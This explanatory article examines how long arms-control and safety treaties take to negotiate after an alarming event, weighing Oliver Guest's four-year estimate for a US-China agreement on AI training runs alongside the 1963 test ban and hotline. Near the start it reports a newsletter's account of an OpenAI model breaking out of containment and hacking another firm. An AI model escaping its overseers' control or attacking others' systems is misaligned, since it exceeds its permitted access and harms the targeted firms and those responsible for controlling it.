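# How long it takes to negotiate a major arms-control or safety treaty after a political trigger

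## What is being timed, and why the answer matters

Arms-control treaties limit or ban weapons. Safety treaties commit states to guard against accidents and other hazards that cross borders, such as fallout from a reactor or damage to the ozone layer. Governments have often negotiated both kinds after an alarming event, taking a few months in some cases and a decade or more in others. Other alarming events never led to a signed treaty.

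That variation now matters to people who work on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), who need to know whether governments frightened by advanced AI would have time to agree on limits before the thing they feared happened. The answer depends on how fast the technology develops and on how long an agreement takes, and the past offers some evidence about the second. In 2023, Oliver Guest of the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that an agreement would take about four years. He also gave a reason to fear that governments would have little time. In a blog post, *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* (2023), he suggested that the alarm might come from an AI system that does serious damage, or from systems that simply look very powerful. Systems that can do either may not be far from the ability to cause an existential catastrophe, one that kills humanity or permanently ruins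 its prospects. Guest offered this as a plausible argument and did not try to prove it. If he is right, the advances that frighten governments would also leave them less time to reach an agreement.

Some campaigners think the warning has already come. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) took its title from an incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of containment and hacked another firm. It also reported that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked for the "tools" to slow down.

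### The points on the clock

Four dates matter in a treaty's history. The *trigger* is the event or discovery after which leaders treat a danger as urgent. *Formal talks* begin when authorised delegations start to negotiate the text. *Signature* is the day states sign the agreed text. *Entry into force* is the day the treaty becomes legally binding, usually after a set number of states have ratified it (formally accepted its obligations).

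The measured time depends heavily on which dates are chosen. In an invented case, an accident at a biological laboratory kills several hundred people in March 2031, and leaders promise a treaty on dangerous experiments. Little happens until December 2037, when a second accident kills thousands. Delegations open formal talks in June 2038 and sign a treaty in April 2039. The treaty enters into force in March 2041.

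| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Formal talks | Signature | 10 months |
| Second accident | Signature | 1 year 4 months |
| First accident | Signature | 8 years 1 month |
| First accident | Entry into force | 10 years |

Every row is accurate, but a diplomat who wants to show that states can move quickly will cite the first, and a sceptic will cite the last. The two middle rows have the same end point and differ only in which accident counts as the trigger. Archives can't settle that choice, because it is a judgement about when leaders began to take the danger seriously, so anyone who gives a span has to say which trigger they chose.

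The dates of real treaties are spread out in the same way. According to IIED's *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC*, states adopted the United Nations climate convention in May 1992 and opened it for signature that June, and it entered into force in March 1994. The gap between adoption and entry into force can be much longer. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties dates from 1969 and, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, entered into force only in January 1980.

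The spans below end at signature unless another end point is named, because negotiators have finished their work by then. The time after signature mostly reflects domestic politics, since ratification gives each government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. Signature also has some legal effect. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind a state to the treaty, but it does oblige the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. For someone worried about a fast-moving danger, the most important date is when behaviour changes, which can be before or after any of the four dates.

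### Warning shots and risk awareness moments

Writers on AI often call the trigger they expect a "warning shot", an event bad enough to reveal a greater danger but not itself the catastrophe. Guest preferred the term *risk awareness moment*, a point after which the relevant audiences are so concerned about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures "become possible, though not inevitable". His examples include national regulation, unilateral action by security agencies, and agreements between countries or companies. The relevant audience depends on the measure. A pact among AI laboratories might need only their leaders to be worried, while regulation needs people in government and perhaps the public to be worried as well.

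He gave two main reasons for the new term. "Warning shot" suggests that an AI system's actions will cause the alarm, but a book or a shift in expert opinion could also cause it. It also suggests a sudden change, when concern might build gradually or in bursts. A smaller reason was that people use "warning shot" for events whether or not they change policy.

The broader term makes timing harder. Investigators can often date an explosion to the minute, but speeches and polls give less precise evidence of when a governing class changed its beliefs, and analysts may recognise the change only in hindsight. If historians infer that leaders were alarmed because they went on to sign a treaty, alarm will always appear to lead promptly to treaties. For past cases it is safer to measure from a datable event and assess separately how frightened the leaders were.

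Guest said that awareness of the dangers of advanced AI is not enough. The necessary measures may be too hard to put in place quickly. Some people who understand the dangers will also see the benefits and decide that the risk is worth taking. Rival states may fail to cooperate even when both want to, because each expects the other to cheat.

### What states must settle before they sign

How quickly a treaty is negotiated depends heavily on how much of the work is done before signature. The United Nations guide, quoting the 1969 convention, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. Its title has no overriding legal effect, so "convention", "protocol" and "agreement" can all name binding instruments. The useful distinctions for timing are what the text must contain and whose consent it needs after signature.

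An *informal agreement* is a commitment between governments that is not a treaty and needs no ratification. Governments often call a text a "declaration" to signal that it states aspirations and is not meant to bind them, as with the Rio Declaration of 1992. Negotiators of such a text can leave out most of what slows a treaty down, including exact definitions, inspection rights and terms of withdrawal. Some binding agreements also skip ratification. States sometimes record a deal in an exchange of notes, which is a pair of matching letters, either to save time or to avoid a vote in the legislature.

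A *framework convention* is a full treaty that postpones the hardest bargaining. It sets general aims and a procedure for making decisions, and leaves the details to later agreements, usually called protocols (InforMEA, *Framework convention*). The 1992 climate convention was one, and the specific requirements for industrialised countries came only with the Kyoto Protocol, which states adopted in December 1997 (LegaCarta, *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*). Counting agreement on aims as the endpoint therefore shortens the measured time by five and a half years. According to the United Nations guide, protocols of this type make treaty-making simpler and faster. That is fair for each step, but signing a framework convention settles less than signing a detailed arms treaty, so the times to signature are not directly comparable.

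*Verification*, the means by which parties check that others are keeping an agreement, often accounts for much of the detail. *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), a paper by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, divides it into monitoring what the parties do, analysing the information technically, and judging whether a party has complied. That judgement is partly political, however good the data are. States can monitor one another with satellites, exchanges of data about their equipment, or inspectors on the ground. Inspections are the most intrusive method and need the most negotiation, because the parties have to agree on access, equipment, training and the protection of secrets.

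In 1988 the UN Disarmament Commission set out the principle that negotiators should address verification at the outset and at every later stage. In practice they have handled it in different ways, as the nuclear history in Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues' *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) shows. In the talks that led to the test ban of 1963, Washington and Moscow could not agree on the number of on-site inspections, so they left underground tests out of the treaty and relied on their own intelligence to detect banned tests. For the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states signed first, and a committee worked out the model for the inspection agreements only after the treaty entered into force in 1970. For START I, the American-Soviet missile treaty of 1991, the two sides wrote the verification rules in full, and the protocol on inspections alone ran to 74 pages. An early signature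 can therefore mean that the parties narrowed the treaty or left some of the work until after signing.

At a workshop described by Mayhew and colleagues, 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers rehearsed a negotiation over nuclear warheads. The emerging view was that states should establish a general framework first and add specifics over time, because an achievable narrow agreement is worth more than an unachievable comprehensive one. Some of the work can also be done before the trigger. UNIDIR notes that research on verification techniques can begin before states agree on obligations.

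The number of parties and the way they decide also matter. Under international law, two thirds of the states present and voting at a treaty conference can, by default, adopt the text. Disarmament bodies have generally preferred consensus. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, explain that consensus means the absence of any formal objection, which is weaker than unanimity. A state may dislike parts of a text, put its reservations on record and still let the text pass. A *consensus rule* makes this procedure compulsory, so any participating state can block a text.

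The standard example is the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body of 65 states in Geneva. It has produced no agreement since the nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996, according to the article *Does the Conference on Disarmament have a future?*, which blames an extreme version of the consensus rule and members who put national preferences above any compromise. Mexico complained to a committee of the UN General Assembly in 2024 that the rule had become a veto that serves a few states. The preference for consensus does have a rationale. Disarmament directly affects national security, and Ebo and Prizeman report that many states consider an outcome without objectors more credible and easier to carry out. A right to vote would not remove all the delay either, because political pressure against using it is often immense, according to UNIDIR's *Breaking the Ice in the Conference on Disarmament*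 (2023). The issue hardly arises in talks between two governments, since each must agree anyway.

### What past cases can predict

A *reference class* is a group of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to a new case to use in predicting it. A *base rate* is how often, or how fast, something happened in that class. Metaculus' *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* notes that many people use the two terms interchangeably.

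The psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrated both in a passage in McKinsey Quarterly. While on a team writing a curriculum, he asked a colleague, Seymour, to stop thinking about their own project and recall how similar teams had fared. Seymour estimated that about 40 percent had failed and that the ones that finished had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman conceded that this was an informal survey. Collins, in *The outside view*, quotes the general method from a 2003 article by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo: find a class of similar past projects, establish the distribution of their outcomes, and then place the new project at a suitable point in that distribution.

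Whether nuclear history holds lessons for an AI agreement is contentious. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw such lessons and sets out the usual objections: AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a type of weapon, it is digital and hard to detect, private actors do much of the development, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology is changing fast in directions that are hard to foresee. Hatz replies that the analogy can be useful without a close likeness, for example by supplying concepts or showing which policies would fail for AI. That seems right, but a forecaster who borrows a duration from nuclear treaties does need a likeness, because the duration carries over only if the things that sped up or slowed down those talks would also affect talks about AI.

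Seymour's answer also had two parts, which correspond to two separate questions about treaties, how long successful negotiations took and how often negotiations succeeded. An answer to the first is easily mistaken for an answer to the second. Imagine ten crises that each lead to talks. Six produce treaties, after one, two, two, three, four and six years, and the other four have produced nothing after ten. The successful talks took three years on average, and four of the six ended within three years. But a government at the start of a new crisis does not know whether its talks will succeed. Only four of all ten crises led to a treaty within three years, so on this record its chance of getting one in that time is 40 percent.

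The failures are also harder to find. The UN Charter requires member states to register the treaties they conclude, and the UN publishes them, but states have no such duty to report talks that fail. Some failures are well known anyway. In June 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, and a UN commission argued over inspections until 1949 without producing a treaty. An average of completed negotiations leaves that case out. Hatz concludes from the early nuclear years that a transformative technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically viable, even though most of them fail.

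## The four-year estimate and the data behind it

Guest's four-year estimate is for one agreement, in which the United States and China would regulate AI training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* sets out the estimate, and Rethink Priorities describes the report as examining how tractable such agreements are and how best to bring them about. The agreement would ban governments and companies from training runs with a high chance of producing a powerful *misaligned* system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Regulators would judge the danger by proxies, such as the amount of computing a run uses. Members would check compliance through monitoring mechanisms in the chips, on-site inspections and dedicated institutions. They would also cooperate to keep AI chips away from countries outside the agreement.

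An agreement covering all of that would look more like START I, with its 74 pages of inspection rules, than like a framework convention. Guest thought a treaty would suit the purpose best, but he gave at least a 40 percent chance that any agreement would be less formal at first.

### What Guest forecast

Guest put the chance of serious negotiations at about 40 percent. The figure assumes that policy elites and the public in both countries have already had a risk awareness moment, and that campaigners push hard for the agreement, with the equivalent of at least ten people working on it full-time. He expected two diplomatic steps. The United States would first agree informally with its main allies on what they wanted, which he thought 60 percent likely. Together they would then open serious talks with China, which he thought 70 percent likely if the first step succeeded. Multiplying the two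 gives 42 percent, which he rounded to 40.

He calls negotiations "serious" only if all sides bargain in good faith and want an agreement enough that they would eventually reach one, unless an existential catastrophe or a point of no return (after which people can no longer do much to reduce the risk) came first. Because this definition assumes eventual success, the four-year estimate applies only to worlds in which the talks succeed.

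In those worlds Guest expected about four years to pass between the risk awareness moment and signature, with a 90 percent range of two to eight years. The range runs from half his estimate to double it, which fits his remark that he had in mind a roughly lognormal distribution with a long tail of slow cases. Because he described a distribution, it is more natural to read two to eight years as a range for the duration itself, although by default his 90 percent ranges show where he expected his own estimate to end up after more research.

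If the forecast's range leaves out 5 percent at each end, one successful negotiation in twenty would finish within two years and about half would finish within four. Multiplying those shares by the 40 percent chance of success gives, at the moment of alarm, about a 2 percent chance of a signed agreement within two years and a 20 percent chance within four. Guest did not do this calculation, and it ignores the possibility that a catastrophe comes first. He had not yet estimated how long governments would have between the alarm and the point of no return, so he could not say whether four years would be soon enough.

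Guest had data for the four-year estimate, but he reached the 40 percent by thinking through the politics. He looked hard for data on how often proposed agreements between countries come about, found nothing good, and was more than 90 percent confident that nobody had published such a dataset.

### The weighted average

Guest started from the record of similar cases, as Kahneman recommends. He chose five reference classes, calculated the mean duration in each, and weighted each class. A *safeguards agreement*, which appears in the third row below, lets the IAEA check that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

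| Reference class | Weight | Mean (years) | Weight × mean | Span measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 | Start of formal talks to signature |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 | Start of formal talks to signature |
| Safeguards agreements of richer states | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the safeguards agreement's entry into force |
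| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 | First written proposal to signature |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 | First written proposal to signature |
| Total | 100% | | 4.54 | |

Guest reported the total as 4.5 years. (He had first posted the longest duration in each class by mistake and later corrected the column to the means, so an early copy of the table would show larger numbers.)

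Safeguards agreements have a fifth of the weight but contribute 1.88 of the 4.54 years, about two fifths of the total. Without them, the average for the other four classes is about 3.3 years (2.66 divided by 0.8). The exact weights matter much less. Weighting all five classes equally would give an average of 4.56 years, almost the same as Guest's. A challenge to the 4.5-year estimate should therefore start with whether safeguards agreements belong in the table.

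There is a case for including the safeguards agreements, because the AI agreement would need extensive inspection and this is the only class in the table that consists entirely of inspection agreements. Guest also left out low-income states because they are less able to build nuclear weapons, so the class covers countries where the checks mattered more. But the span covers more than negotiation. It starts when a state joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which may be well before safeguards talks begin, and some governments without a weapons programme may have been in no hurry. It ends at entry into force, so it also includes time after signature that the other rows exclude. The 9.4-year figure is reasonable evidence that inspection arrangements can take effect long after the commitments they are meant to check, but it is probably much too high as an estimate of how long frightened governments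 would need to negotiate.

### Different clocks and shared cases

The clock also starts at different points in the other four rows. For the two classes of nuclear arms agreements, it starts with formal talks. For the two multilateral classes, it starts with the first written proposal, which can come before the talks. If a proposal circulated for a year before delegations met, that year would count in the multilateral classes but not in the nuclear ones. The average of 4.54 mixes these spans, so it does not measure any single stage of a negotiation.

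None of the durations is measured from a political trigger. Guest listed this as a limitation, because governments can make progress towards an agreement before formal talks begin. For example, according to Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the United States and the Soviet Union had already been bargaining over a complete test ban for six years when serious work on the limited ban began in July 1963.

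The classes also share cases. SALT I, the first agreement between the superpowers to limit strategic nuclear arms, is in the first two rows. The second row contains only two other treaties, the INF treaty on shorter-range missiles and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its mean comes from three negotiations. The fifth row is a subset of the fourth, and both use a dataset compiled by the political scientist Nicole Simonelli, so half of the total weight depends on one researcher's decisions about what counts as a first proposal.

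Overlap between the classes makes the evidence look more plentiful and more consistent than it is. In Guest's weighted distribution, 90 percent of the durations fell between 2.1 and 9.4 years, but he warned that this understates the spread because the calculation treats the classes as independent. He tried to allow for this by judgement, though he said doing so felt dubious.

Every class also leaves out unfinished negotiations. That is defensible for a forecast that assumes success, but it means the possibility of failure is accounted for only by the 40 percent, the part of the forecast without data.

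### From 4.5 years to four

Guest then adjusted the average for ways AI talks might differ from past ones. He gave each adjustment a rough size, not a number.

He expected quicker talks mainly because he thought fear of catastrophe would motivate leaders more strongly than it had in the past cases. He also made a moderate allowance for better technology, since language models might help negotiators find compromises that both sides like, and a small one for preparatory work that researchers could do before the alarm.

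Two small adjustments went the other way. AI is somewhat harder to verify than much of what earlier agreements covered, such as nuclear weapons, although Guest thought regulating computing hardware would reduce the difficulty. International agreements also seem to have become rarer since the end of the Cold War.

He recognised that fear might not speed up negotiations as much as one would expect. Leaders who badly want to reduce the risk may still negotiate slowly, because they don't yet know which measures work and want to keep their options open while they find out. This seems a serious problem for an agreement on training runs. If a treaty sets a limit on computing and researchers then discover that some runs below the limit are just as dangerous, the parties have to renegotiate the text. Even a frightened government has a legitimate reason to wait if it expects to learn a lot in the next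 year.

The adjustments are a little larger than the half-year difference between 4.5 and four, because the average mostly starts from the beginning of talks or a first proposal, while the four years start from the risk awareness moment. Guest thought the lag between these points would be a matter of months. If it were six months, his unadjusted figure would be about five years, and the adjustments would remove one year, or a fifth.

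That is still less than the effect of choosing to include the safeguards row, which adds 1.2 years to the average. Without that row the average is 3.3 years, and cutting it in the same proportion as Guest cut his 4.5 would give about 2.9 years. The fear adjustment gets most of the attention because it is the more interesting claim, and a later section tests it.

### Who makes the first proposal

Averages don't explain why some negotiations take longer than others, and for a long time researchers had little evidence beyond case studies. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006) wrote in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* that scholars knew very little about what happens during these negotiations, because nobody had collected data on many agreements across different fields. They built a dataset of 170 multilateral agreements, recording how long the talks lasted, who made the first proposal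 and how many states took part.

Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, used data on 168 agreements to test several possible influences on the length of talks. She found that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks on security took longer, while talks on other subjects were shorter.

The security half of that result is hard to interpret because a correlation in past agreements can't separate two possible explanations. An international organisation may bring procedures and expectations that slow down a military bargain. Or such organisations may tend to take up security problems that powerful states have already failed to settle, which would take a long time to negotiate whoever wrote the first draft.

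The heaviest class in Guest's table contains only security agreements that a great power proposed. It leaves out security talks that an international organisation started, which Simonelli found took longer. If a United Nations body proposed the first draft of an AI agreement, the 3.2 years for that class might well be too low. Simonelli's data are less relevant to talks between the United States and China alone, because they cover only multilateral agreements.

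### Why states hold out for better terms

Fearon offers a theory of why states delay an agreement that would benefit all of them. In his account, states first bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt, then have to enforce the one they chose. Earlier theorists had concentrated on enforcement, where each side is tempted to cheat. They argued that the threat of retaliation deters cheating when there is a long "shadow of the future", meaning that states care about later gains and expect to go on dealing with each other. Fearon accepts this but argues that the same long shadow makes bargaining harder, because states have more reason to hold out for better terms when a treaty will bind them for decades.

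An invented example shows the size of the effect. Two states can sign either of two treaties. Each treaty gives the state it favours six units of benefit a year and the other state four. Without a treaty, neither gets anything. All benefits end on a fixed date.

Suppose that date is 30 years away. A state that gives in today collects 4 × 30 = 120 units. If it holds out and its rival gives in after ten years, it collects 6 × 20 = 120, so holding out is better only if the rival would give in sooner than that. If the date is only three years away, giving in today yields 4 × 3 = 12 units and holding out for one year yields 6 × 2 = 12, so holding out is better only if the rival would give in in less than a year.

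The example also shows how Guest's fear adjustment could work. If each state lost six units for every year without a treaty, the longest worthwhile wait in the 30-year case would fall from ten years to five. The effect depends on both states feeling that loss, because a government that is less frightened than its rival can wait for the rival to concede.

In a June 1955 memo that Fearon quotes, John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. He and President Eisenhower thought the arms race was costly but expected the Soviets to tire of it first. Other scholars had concluded that American officials preferred an arms race to any conceivable agreement. In Fearon's reading, the two sides may well have had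 a common interest in ending the race, and the obstacle was disagreement over whose terms to accept.

His trade examples suggest that outside deadlines can break such a stalemate. In the Kennedy Round of world trade talks, which ended in 1967, the negotiators' own deadlines had little effect. The key concessions came just before the authority Congress had given the American government to negotiate ran out. But two rounds later, the parties let that kind of deadline pass three times.

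Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2014), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, tested the theory that states bargain harder when they expect an agreement to last a long time. If so, agreements with an end date should be quicker to negotiate. In a random sample of agreements from different fields, the bargaining phase was twice as long for agreements without an end date as for those that had one or were otherwise short-term.

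This suggests including an expiry date when speed matters most and accepting a longer negotiation when durability matters more. But states choose whether to include an end date, and they may do so more often when the stakes are low or the parties already have good relations, which could itself explain the faster negotiations. The doubling is also an average across different kinds of agreement and may not hold for security treaties. An expiry date is still attractive for an AI agreement. It would give each side less reason to hold out for better terms and would suit governments that expected to learn more about the technology, though the parties would have to negotiate again when the agreement expired.

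### What trade talks add

The most detailed statistics come from trade. Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news reports for the dates when governments announced that they would negotiate and when they reached a deal, and found an average gap of 28 months. That is shorter than the mean in any of Guest's classes, but it excludes the time between deal and signature, often weeks or months, when lawyers turn the deal into a contract.

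They used a standard method for durations, the Cox proportional hazards model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the rate at which talks still going on at time t reach a deal, and h₀(t) is the rate for a baseline negotiation. Each x is a feature of the talks, such as whether the countries come from the same region. Its β measures how much that feature raises or lowers the rate, so a negative β means longer talks.

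Moser and Rose estimated a β of −0.642 for the logarithm of the number of parties. Doubling the number of parties therefore lowers the chance of finishing at any given moment by about 36 percent (2^−0.642 ≈ 0.64). For talks that spanned more than one region, β was −0.687, which roughly halves that chance. Richer countries and countries more open to trade finished sooner.

The paper also lists the rounds of world trade talks. They lengthened overall as membership grew, but less consistently than the paper suggests. The first Geneva round took six months with 23 participants, and the Uruguay Round took 91 months with 123. Yet the Torquay round took seven months with 38 participants, while the later Dillon Round took 22 months with only 26. Something besides the number of participants made the later rounds slower, and a harder agenda is an obvious candidate.

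The number of parties may also affect how long Guest's preferred route to an agreement would take. He thought it about 50 percent likely that the most tractable format would be an informal deal among the United States and its allies, followed by talks with China. He gave 30 percent to talks between the United States and China alone. The effect of including the allies depends on how far they act together. The trade results suggest that talks will take longer if each ally insists on its own terms.

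Deeper agreements, which demand more of governments, also tend to take longer. *Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich, 2016) examined 198 trade negotiations since 1990 and found that democracies generally finished faster, perhaps because elections act as deadlines. But democratic leaders became reluctant once a treaty required governments to go beyond their established commitments on about 19 percent or more of its subject matter. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* also found that deeper agreements took longer to negotiate and ratify, but it associated political constraints, which are often found in democracies, with longer talks. The evidence is therefore more consistent on depth than on democracy. An agreement on training runs would consist almost entirely of new commitments.

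These findings don't transfer neatly to arms control, because trade negotiators don't have to open military sites to a rival's inspectors and a bad tariff deal rarely threatens a country's survival. The direction of the effects (more parties and deeper commitments slow talks) is more likely to carry over than their size. Moser and Rose also included only signed agreements, so none of the 88 is an unfinished negotiation like the Doha Round. That round, which appears in their list of world rounds, had already run for more than ten years without a result when they wrote.

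Some conflicts never lead to negotiations. Lechner and Wüthrich found that differences between countries' starting positions affected whether they began to negotiate but not how long the talks lasted, though they had expected large differences to lengthen the talks. Fearon makes a similar point about enforcement. In the 1950s the United States regarded disarmament proposals as unenforceable without on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union refused, and what bargaining took place was not serious. Serious bargaining came in the early 1960s, over the limited test ban, which needed no inspectors. Guest treated the difficulty of verifying AI as a small reason to expect longer talks. If Fearon is right, poor verification may do more to prevent serious talks than to lengthen them, which would lower the 40 percent but leave the four-year estimate about the same.

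## The test ban and the hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which needed no inspectors, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allows them underground. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963, nine months after the two superpowers came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The three governments had been arguing about a test ban for years before the Cuban Missile Crisis, and most of the text they signed was also older than the crisis. Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of the 2010 New START treaty, writes in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* that the crisis "deeply shook the leaders on both sides" and gave them their first impetus to pursue real arms control.

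### From Castle Bravo to deadlock in Geneva

Fallout caused the first alarm about nuclear testing. On 1 March 1954, local time, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific in a test called Castle Bravo. The yield was 15 megatons, not the expected 8. A military analysis that May found that such an explosion could contaminate about 5,000 square miles at levels hazardous to human life. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and radiation contributed to one crew member's death, according to Burr and Montford (2003) in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a history with 65 declassified American documents.

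President Eisenhower soon became interested in halting tests, partly because he thought it would improve the country's image. The Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the weapons, and senior Pentagon officials wanted to continue testing, and he was reluctant to overrule them. The question remained unresolved for four years. Bravo is a doubtful trigger if a trigger has to make leaders treat a danger as urgent, because it alarmed the public far more than it alarmed the people who could stop the tests.

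The Soviet Union put pressure on the United States and Britain at the end of March 1958 by announcing that it would stop nuclear testing unilaterally. Eisenhower, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, first asked a conference of scientists whether anyone could police a ban. The scientists concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They left unclear who would staff the posts and how to decide whether a suspicious tremor justified an inspection. Eisenhower then offered a one-year moratorium, and formal talks on a permanent ban on all tests opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958.

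The negotiators spent years on those two gaps in the scientists' report. Seismometers could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet Union at first demanded what amounted to a veto over each visit.

A scientific mistake made the negotiations harder. In January 1959 the Americans announced new data suggesting that far more earthquakes would look like explosions than the experts had thought, which implied more inspections. The Soviet delegation called this a diversion. It was right to doubt the numbers, because the US Air Force had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. The Air Force's work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

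By the spring of 1960 the two sides had agreed on the outline of a ban that would exempt small underground tests, which a temporary moratorium would cover. They still had to settle the length of the moratorium and the number of inspections. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the talks collapsed for the rest of Eisenhower's presidency, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. They resumed under President Kennedy in 1961 but soon stalled again. The Soviet Union ended the existing pause in testing that September, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States resumed its own tests within weeks. The two countries exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

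Both sides proposed partial bans like the one eventually agreed before the missile crisis. Eisenhower offered a ban confined to the atmosphere in April 1959, and Kennedy and Macmillan made a similar offer, without international inspections, in September 1961. Khrushchev rejected both. That November the Soviets proposed banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with an indefinite, uninspected moratorium on underground tests, and the West refused. On 27 August 1962, less than two months before the missile crisis began, Washington and London presented two complete draft treaties, one banning all tests and the other banning tests only in those three environments. Moscow quickly turned down both.

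### From the crisis to signature

Kennedy and Khrushchev returned to the test ban in the messages of 28 October 1962 that ended the crisis. Khrushchev wanted to continue exchanging views on banning nuclear weapons. Kennedy answered that "as we step back from danger" they might make real progress, and he named a test ban as a priority, according to the US State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the exchange.

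On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the end of the crisis made it possible to settle the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests. He accepted two or three on-site inspections a year, having insisted since late 1961 that none were necessary. He believed he was meeting an American offer, because the Soviets understood that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had told their deputy foreign minister that two to four would be enough. Dean denied saying this. Kennedy wrote in his reply, which the White House published as *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten, down from the twelve to twenty that Washington had previously demanded.

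The gap over inspections narrowed a little more. Before talks in New York in January 1963, Kennedy authorised his negotiator to settle for five, but the Soviets would discuss only two or three. In March Macmillan put the public positions at three and seven, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on his letter to Kennedy. That month Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection. In May the MP Mrs Butler told the House of Commons that the Western insistence on a few more inspections was "intolerable hair-splitting" (Hansard, 1963).

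The gap between three and seven inspections was not the only obstacle to a deal. In his *Message From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*, Kennedy said he would find it awkward to agree on a number before he knew whether the rest of the verification system could be settled, and Burr and Montford think other problems would have blocked a deal anyway. Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had privately valued inspection as a way to get "qualified observers" into the country.

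In a private *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, delivered on 11 April, Kennedy called the dispute over Dean's figure an "honest misunderstanding" and suggested sending a senior representative to Moscow. Within days, he and Macmillan sent Khrushchev a joint letter on the test ban, and the three leaders agreed to high-level talks. Kennedy announced the talks on 10 June in a speech at American University in Washington. He called for an easing of the Cold War and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt.

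Ten days later the superpowers signed a different agreement to set up a direct communications link between their capitals, soon known as the hotline. They completed it in Geneva at the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, where the test-ban talks had stalled. *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), made each government responsible for the link on its own territory and for getting messages promptly to its leader. The agreement took effect the day it was signed, just under eight months after the crisis. It was quick partly because the idea was old. PNND, a network of legislators who work on disarmament, dates the first drafts of a hotline to 1954 and describes the crisis as the final impetus.

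On 2 July in East Berlin, Khrushchev called for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The American envoy Averell Harriman and the British envoy Lord Hailsham met him in Moscow on 15 July. Khrushchev began by withdrawing even his offer of two or three inspections. The envoys recorded that they would have preferred a ban on all tests, and the discussion moved to the limited ban.

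The Soviets accepted the Western draft of August 1962 except for two clauses, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. One allowed some peaceful nuclear explosions, and the other let a country withdraw if another country's test threatened its security. On 17 July the Americans gave up the first clause in exchange for Soviet acceptance of the second.

The wording of the withdrawal clause took longer. The Americans needed the clause to win over the Senate, but the Soviets refused to let it mention nuclear explosions, possibly because that would seem aimed at China. The negotiators settled on "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty. Harriman and Hailsham set aside the non-aggression pact by saying that they would have to consult their allies, and the two sides left it to the closing communiqué. The three delegations initialled the treaty on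 25 July, ten days after they started, and their governments signed it on 5 August. It entered into force on 10 October, after the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

### What made the last stage quick

The table gives the time to signature from six starting points.

| Clock starts | Date | Time to signature |
|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo | 1 March 1954 | 9 years 5 months |
| Formal talks in Geneva | 31 October 1958 | 4 years 9 months |
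| First Western offer of an atmospheric ban | 13 April 1959 | Nearly 4 years 4 months |
| Western draft of the limited treaty | 27 August 1962 | 11 months |
| End of the Cuban crisis | 28 October 1962 | 9 months |
| Moscow talks | 15 July 1963 | 3 weeks |

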